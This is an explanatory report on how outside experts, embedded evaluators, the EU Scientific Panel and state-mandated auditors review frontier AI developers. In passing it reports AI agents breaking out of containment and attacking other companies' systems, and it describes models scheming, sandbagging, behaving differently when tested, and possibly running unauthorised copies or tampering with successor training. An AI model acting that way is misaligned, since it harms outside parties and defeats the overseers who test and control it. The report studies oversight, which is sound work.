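# Independent technical experts in the oversight of advanced AI research: what outside review can and cannot establish

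## What outside technical review is and who carries it out

Outside review is the examination of an AI system, or of its developer's practices or claims, by people who do not work for the developer. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models and publish a good deal about the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why that is not enough. Many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more cannot solve the problem by itself. A company under pressure to release a model also has a motive to judge it leniently. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that do this kind of reviewing, and so have a stake in the conclusion, but the same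 reasons are used to justify outside checks on company accounts and food safety, and they do not depend on who gives them.

### From training to release

A large AI model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, first to make the model better at predicting text from an enormous body of writing, and later to make it follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

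Developers start using a new model internally before they release it, often long before. Employees use it for coding and experiments, including work on the model that will replace it. For the release, the developer adds safeguards, publishes a system card (the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards) and gives customers access. Some models are never released, or are released only to a few chosen customers. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to keep some of their more dangerous systems in-house, where people who test public products won't find them.

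Reviewing AI research differs from inspecting a finished product mainly because a model can act, and do harm, while it is still in training or used only by employees. A company's riskiest model may be one it has not released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) might, for example, run copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor at that stage. It also cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, and argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was preparing to become an evaluator with inside access when it published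 the paper, but the timing of the incident does support the argument.

Tests just before release are also hurried. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the usual notice is 10 to 14 days. The findings soon go out of date because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

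The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, holds that outsiders' own tests are most valuable on models that are close to release or already out, because the findings then reflect real capabilities and not "development artifacts". A half-trained checkpoint may well have quirks that later training removes, so it is a poor basis for judging the finished product. But that doesn't justify leaving a checkpoint unexamined when the company is already using it for real work.

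### Three arrangements, and the bodies involved

Outside experts become reviewers in three ways, which differ in who picks the expert and what can happen if the expert finds a problem.

In one form of outside review, a public authority asks technical experts for advice but keeps the power to decide. The most formal example is the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the European AI Office. The developer does not choose its reviewers, and the authority can use any legal powers it has to act on their advice.

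In another, a law requires a company to hire an auditor, an outside body that checks the company's practices or claims against a stated standard. Illinois's SB 315 is a state-level example. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would place outside evaluators in frontier companies, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

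In the remaining arrangement, so far the usual one, a developer invites an evaluator to look at a model or a document. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI systems or assesses their risks. The developer picks the evaluator and has a large say in the timing, the scope and what is made public, typically under a contract that the public never sees. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a time, with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic announced its first such partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

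An invited evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, if the contract allows, the public, but cannot make the company act. Broadband Breakfast quoted Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Real cases do not always fit one arrangement. In late September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will thus have auditors without a law behind them. The organisations that do the work also move between roles. These are the ones that matter most:

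- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release and by agreement with the developer.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, does similar testing for the American government.
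- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, and how far they can speed up AI research.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, which it defines in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as models "covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals".
- Transluce is a nonprofit research group that builds tools for analysing what AI agents do, and investigates incidents.
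- Redwood Research is a nonprofit concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

Only METR appears in two of the three arrangements. It says it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, and it has also reviewed models at the invitation of most of the large American developers. Brundage and colleagues credit testing by the two government institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is some of the better evidence that outside review has any practical effect.

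### What a review can answer

Reviewers may be asked four different kinds of question, and a good answer to one can be worthless as an answer to another.

Some outside reviews measure what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks or questions, for example in hacking or biology, and scores the results. The aim is to find the upper limit of the model's ability, because a developer that learns its model is good at hacking can restrict who gets to use that ability. Much of METR's work is of this kind.

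Outside reviewers can study what a model tends to do as well as what it is able to do. A model may be able to deceive its operators and never try, or try often and do it badly. Apollo Research began a pilot study of such tendencies at OpenAI in November 2026. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the means by which people align and control them. They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to do so, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. The pilot includes internal use because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Records of ordinary work are less open to this problem than staged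 tests.

Testing a model cannot show whether a company's practices match its promises. If a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working on its systems, somebody has to check whether the monitors cover every agent and what happens after an alarm. Brundage and colleagues call this work verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, since someone who examines only one component may mistake it for the whole. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by over 100 people in the field, similarly calls for outsiders to assess training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as the models. METR did some of this work in March 2026, when it attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents to test how well those systems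 worked.

Some developers now write risk reports, in which they assess how dangerous their models are and argue that the risk is acceptable. An outside reviewer judges whether that argument holds, and may do so without running any tests. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning in October 2025 with one on sabotage, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of another in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

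An argument of this sort depends on answers to the other questions. A developer might argue that its model could not carry out a certain attack, that it could but has shown no tendency to, or that it would be caught if it tried. The first claim rests on capability tests, the second on evidence about the model's tendencies, and the third on the company's own monitoring. A reviewer who accepts that evidence as given has checked only the reasoning that connects it to the conclusion.

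### Confirming the developer's work, or testing afresh

The Frontier Model Forum separates reviews by method. Outsiders examine the developer's existing work in a "confirmation" and apply their own methods in a "robustness assessment."

Assessors can confirm a developer's findings in three ways. In replication, they run the developer's tests again with the same prompts and scoring, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This can expose errors in the original set-up or scores that shift with slight changes to a prompt's wording. Replication needs nearly the same version of the model and full documentation, which the Forum admits is often hard to arrange, and a model's results vary from one run to the next anyway. In a methodology review, assessors consider whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, for instance whether a hacking contest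 tests offensive skill or only a knack for puzzles. They don't re-run the test, so they will miss faults that appear only when it is running. A holistic review covers the whole chain of reasoning from evidence to conclusion and looks for flaws such as treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Its weakness is that reviewers rely on documents that describe how safeguards should operate, which may differ from how they operate in practice.

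Robustness assessment includes open-ended testing, where the outsiders decide what to measure and how, and adversarial testing, where they try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum concedes that these methods vary in quality and that even expert testers may miss a way past the safeguards that someone else finds after release.

The difference matters most when the developer's test measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company concludes that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it scores badly on a written test about pathogens. Outsiders who replicate the test will get the same low score and may appear to have confirmed the conclusion. A methodology review could show that the test measures book knowledge and not practical help, but somebody would have to design and run a different test to find out how much practical help the model gives. Agreement between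 two independent methods is therefore much stronger evidence than a successful replication. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the outsiders may have had a different version of the model, better prompts or less time.

The Forum adds supplementation, in which outside specialists provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. This work can be useful, but it is hardly a check on the developer. The work of OpenAI's first group of embedded assessors includes some of each type. Transluce's six-week assignment is to review the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so it is mainly confirmation. Apollo is investigating a question of its own. Goodfire, another research company, will analyse models during training runs. It will publish its findings, but the "primary audience" for its work is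 OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### From invited testing to embedded evaluators

METR's list of its risk assessments begins in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The entries for the next two years are evaluations of particular models, most of them done with the developer's cooperation. Reviews of the developers' own methods and arguments first appear in October 2025. The 2026 entries include the exercise on Anthropic's internal monitoring and, in August, an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In September the heads of several frontier companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like access". That month Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October it announced in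 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Reuters reported that the team had six people, with company hardware and office space. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, agreed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees.

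## Experts appointed by a government or regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic invited the evaluators who began work inside the two companies in late 2026. A public authority with the right legal powers can send in experts a company did not choose. The EU has such powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and it used some of them for the first time in August 2026. The British and American government institutes have no comparable powers. China requires a second expert review of certain research before the work starts.

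### Who is responsible for the decision

Nuclear regulators have worked with outside experts for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets international nuclear safety standards, published guidance on the practice in *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (GSG-4, 2013). The guide's main principle is that a regulator may take advice on any technical matter but remains responsible for its decisions. The regulator therefore needs enough competence of its own to recognise when it needs help, ask the expert the right question and judge the answer.

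If a regulator can't tell good advice from bad, the adviser makes the decision in practice, and nobody can hold the adviser accountable. This is harder to avoid in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor design stays much the same for years, while a developer may replace a model within months, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or for a few evaluators. An AI regulator probably needs advisers more than a nuclear regulator does, and will have more trouble finding staff who can assess their advice.

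Under the EU's AI Act, the Scientific Panel advises and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, decides. GSG-4 recommends the same division of work.

### Choosing the Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details. The Commission issues a public call for applications and chooses the members. It also sets the panel's size, up to 60, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They need up-to-date expertise in AI, its effects or a field relevant to enforcing the Act, and they may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The Commission appoints a chair and vice-chair from among the members, on the members' recommendation.

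The regulation also requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets one to three seats, although the minimum applies only if the country has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the expertise it needs.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticised the quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), while the Commission was reviewing applications. He wrote that the member states had pressed for them, and could do so because the Commission needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could supply someone ready for the job. In his experience, EU expert groups had too many AI generalists, and he wanted people who had uncovered the abilities and risks of general-purpose models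 from outside the companies that build them.

The panel appointed by the European Commission looks better than feared. The Commission's published list has 60 members, 49 of them from the EU, Iceland or Norway, with at least one from every EU country. The other 11 include nationals of Canada, the United States, Britain and China. Members include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Most members are academics, however, and the list is weak evidence of how many could evaluate a frontier model themselves.

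The appointments also came late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's warnings for a year from August 2025, until its own full powers over general-purpose models began. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so there was no panel to give warnings for ten of those twelve months.

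### Issuing a qualified alert

Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a general-purpose model. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model "with systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the most capable models, which could do serious damage across the EU because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their providers have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks.

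1. Members of the panel can start preparing an alert at any time, on their own initiative. They have to give a contact at the provider and set out the facts and their reasons.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. With 60 members, that means 31.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask the panel for more information, in which case the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
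4. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board. A rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two other members of the panel then advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

A majority of the panel can make the AI Office consider a danger quickly, but cannot make it investigate. Under the regulation, the AI Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for information, but not if it closes an alert. Officials would still find an alert awkward to ignore, because they would be overruling more than half of their own experts.

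Getting evidence may be the harder problem, because the panel cannot demand anything from a company directly. A rapporteur can ask the AI Office to request a company's documents if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) support it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and has two weeks to process it. Members do not appoint their own rapporteurs, so they need the Commission's cooperation both to get a rapporteur and to get the documents.

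If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read them, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but if an alert were based on such documents, up to 57 of the 60 members would vote on it without having seen the main evidence and would largely have to trust their three colleagues.

Members also have a financial reason to wait for instructions. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office requests. The regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, although these are the part of their work that depends least on the Commission.

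### What the Commission can demand from a company

The Commission can use its own powers without an alert. Under Article 91, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any further information needed to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. According to an article on Mondaq, a website for commentary by law firms, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

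The company itself writes the answers to a request of this kind. The threat of a fine makes an outright lie risky, but the Commission may still want to check, for example, whether the barriers around a test work as described.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, *Article 92*, the office may do this to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert". It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel.

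The Act is vague about what these experts may see. It mentions APIs, the interfaces through which outside software sends requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission has since settled the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August.

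The Commission may now ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while an evaluator is interacting with the model. This access can equal or exceed what the company's employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can tell it to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a company could otherwise learn what the tests were and adapt its model to them.

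Access to the weights matters because an evaluator with only API access sees just the model's answers. With the weights, the evaluator can study the computations behind those answers, or train the model further to check whether it has been sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave an example in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). METR had called its own evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

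Uuk welcomed the broad access but asked for an explicit right to examine a model both with and without its safeguards, since safeguards can hide a dangerous ability. He also wanted the length of an evaluation to depend on the model's complexity and risk. The adopted rules on evaluations include neither request and leave the time limit and other conditions to be set in each individual decision. The Commission could probably still obtain a version without safeguards, at least where employees use one, because its list of kinds of access is open-ended.

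It will not automatically get everything on that list, because the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a company could challenge in court any demand it thinks excessive. Sharing a model's weights also creates a security risk, since they are easier to steal when more people hold copies. The regulation therefore requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

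The Commission can choose its evaluators through an open call, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure, and it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The company may object that an expert lacks independence or does not meet the other legal criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment. An objection justifies ending an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails one of these criteria.

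### What can follow an evaluation

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the evaluators' findings under Article 92 have raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

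Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures much sooner, such as keeping a model off the EU market, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

In his comments on the draft, Uuk objected that the Commission could order interim measures only before it opened formal proceedings. An investigation of a complex model may take a long time, and new dangers could emerge partway through. The adopted text still provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings", so the Commission would have to rely on its ordinary powers to act on anything it learned later.

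### The powers in use

In May 2026, a few months before its powers began, the Commission still depended on AI companies to grant access voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about its Mythos model but had not agreed to any access, and a Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for it.

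The enforcement powers became available on 2 August, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq describes two sets, one about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies received the safety requests and about 20 received those on copyright. Mondaq's higher figure may cover both sets. Virkkunen also said that the recipients included Chinese companies, and that the Commission had sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

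On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models.

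Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed the claim that both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. She had not verified the report, though the Commission has since confirmed that it sent both companies requests about the incidents.

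After the special meeting, panel members supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result.

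The question about every case is useful because the public knows mainly about incidents that the companies or their victims chose to disclose. But writing questions uses little of what 60 experts can do, and checking the answers will take more work. The Commission reported no qualified alert or Article 92 evaluation in its account of the November meeting. The panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control should cover. So the EU has used its power to ask for information but, as far as the public record shows, has not used its power to examine a model directly.

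### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

The agents in these incidents escaped during tests, and it is uncertain whether the AI Act applied to them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reported that some lawyers think these provisions put testing outside the Commission's authority.

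A Commission official replied, in comments that Punto Informatico published, that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase. However, the official considers that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Punto Informatico called this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

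The purpose of the exemption supports the Commission's position. The exemption lets researchers work without regulatory supervision while the model cannot harm anyone outside, but an agent that is attacking another company plainly can. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption.

The wording favours the companies, and the Commission would probably lose if a court read it literally. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a model that breaks out has not been supplied to anyone. The rule on real-world testing seems to concern planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an escape poorly.

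The AI Office may be able to avoid arguing for a while about whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, so the office can ask how they contain, test and secure the models they sell. Several of its questions are about this. An Article 92 evaluation of an unreleased model would be much harder to justify, because that power covers only models that meet the Act's definition. If a model is already on sale when a test goes wrong, the exemption for research before release should not help its developer.

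Even if the Commission is right, the Act begins to apply to an unreleased model only once the model has escaped, so experts appointed under Article 92 could not use the Commission's argument to inspect a dangerous checkpoint that was still contained. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also excludes a company's own models if their use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that writes the code for the next commercial model is essential for providing a product.

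### Other countries' arrangements

The British and American institutes employ experts directly, so they need outside experts less than the EU does, but they lack the EU's legal powers. China's ethics review differs from all of these because it examines a research project before any model exists.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the experts | What access they can compel | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
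| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission, after an open call | None directly; a third of the members can back a request for documents through the AI Office | The AI Office must decide on a qualified alert within two weeks, but may close it |
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | European Commission | The model, and if needed its weights, code and infrastructure, provided the Act covers it | The Commission decides on measures, and the company must obey binding ones |
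| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, as employer | None; developers agree to give access | Nobody has a legal duty to act on its findings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Department of Commerce, as employer | None under its 2025 mandate | Nobody has a legal duty under that mandate |
| China's second ethics review | A local or sector authority | The research plan and the first review, which the applicant must submit | The institution's ethics committee must decide on the basis of the experts' opinion |

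When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. The institute hires its own researchers and engineers and negotiates access with each developer. This has worked better than one might expect. By May 2026, while the Commission was still holding meetings about Mythos, the institute had tested the model, and The Decoder described it as the only public body to have done so directly. A developer may well be more willing to give a sensitive model to people who can find its faults and have no power to fine the developer. But a developer can also refuse access or set terms that suit it, and the institute has no legal power to insist.

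The American centre has a similar formal position. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce gave it its present name and a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. Its predecessor had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that covered access to major new models before and after release. The state audit laws and the White House accord instead rely on auditors hired by the companies.

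In the language of GSG-4, the British government has built the competence to judge a model but has not given that competence to a regulator that can act on its judgements. The Commission has the legal power to act but relies on outsiders for much of the judgement. Virkkunen told TVN24 that models had become so advanced that assessing them was increasingly difficult, and that the work needed great expertise and enough time. The Commission would need some of that expertise in-house to choose between advisers who disagreed.

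China's general rules are the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023 and which took effect that December. An institution that plans research with ethical risks submits it to an ethics committee, usually its own. For research on a special list, the institution also has to apply to the local or sector authority, which assembles at least five experts for a second review. Members of the institution's committee cannot take part. The authority normally replies within 30 days, and the committee then bases its decision on the experts' opinion.

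Three entries on the list concern AI. They cover algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes, highly autonomous decision systems for uses that pose safety or health risks, and systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A frontier model may fall under one of these, but the list has no entry for general capability, hacking ability or research that automates AI development. The rules also waive the second review where the state already regulates an activity and includes ethical compliance in its supervision. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published separate draft rules for AI ethics, which kept the second review.

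This system covers research that the EU exempts, because the review comes before the research and does not depend on a product going on sale. However, the experts are judging a plan, so they can object to a project's purpose or to missing safeguards but cannot measure what a model will be able to do once trained. The rules partly allow for this by requiring repeat reviews of listed projects, generally at least every six months, but the institution's own committee conducts these, not the outside experts.

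## Auditors chosen by the company, under state law or voluntary accords

American lawmakers have mostly set or recognised a standard and left companies to choose their own auditors. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will designate and register auditors but does not require developers to hire one, and New York only requires developers to describe how they use outsiders. In September 2026, six companies also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator in a non-binding accord with President Trump.

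| | Who is covered | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who gets the report | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer | Compliance with the law's safety and transparency duties | The developer, then the public and state officials, with redactions | No automatic penalty, but the Attorney General can sue over the breach itself |
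| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Any developer that chooses to hire one | The risks of an AI system or model | No rule | No penalty; a court may take the audit into account |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Normally the audited company | Those controls | The audited company | Nothing automatic |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer chooses | No duty to share it | Nothing automatic |
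| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

The Illinois duty comes from the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit rules apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. Only a few companies are likely to qualify.

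Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. An Illinois auditor can therefore ask how a company handles an unreleased model. The EU's AI Act may not cover such a model until it escapes.

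The state does not license or approve auditors. An auditor must be competent and have employed or contracted with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But the audit rules do not stop a company from replacing its auditor the next year because it disliked the report.

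Auditors check whether the company has complied with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, published reports and statements about risk. This mostly means checking whether the company followed a framework it wrote itself. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so a company with an ambitious framework may fail where one that promised little could easily pass. Josephine Schwab, a researcher with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, makes this objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, and it applies to Illinois's law too. A company that falls short of its framework can weaken the framework instead of improving its practice, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

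The audit could go much deeper because the same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. Before confirming that the company had complied, a demanding auditor might want to examine the tests behind the claim or run new ones, while a less demanding auditor might only compare the claim with the company's own files. The Act requires work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has few of these so far, so the first auditors will probably decide for themselves how far to go. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gives people in AI safety about a year and a half to build the expertise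 the law will need.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, although the audit rules give officials no right to demand one.

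A bad audit report does not itself trigger a penalty, but it may provide evidence if the Attorney General sues a company for skipping the audit, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. Publicity may worry companies more, since customers and investors will be able to read about any deviation the auditor found, unless the company can justify redacting it.

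### California's verifiers and its register of auditors

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 creates a state designation for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called independent verification organisations. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has to consider whether a candidate has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Verifiers may accept market rates from those companies, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending or removing a verifier,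 for instance over misrepresentations in an audit report or cybersecurity lapses.

No developer has to hire a verifier, and the law does not require a verifier to give the state its findings about a company. Verifiers send the agency and the legislature an annual report about themselves, including their methods and changes in their funding.

An early draft gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed this presumption. Under the final law, a court may treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive. This applies whether or not the company passed,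 so an injured person could presumably cite a critical audit against the developer. A developer that expects criticism may therefore prefer not to be audited.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the same agency before they sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The law covers audits of all kinds of AI, including hiring software. Registration is mostly disclosure, and the agency does not have to test an auditor's competence. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure, and the agency publishes them with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

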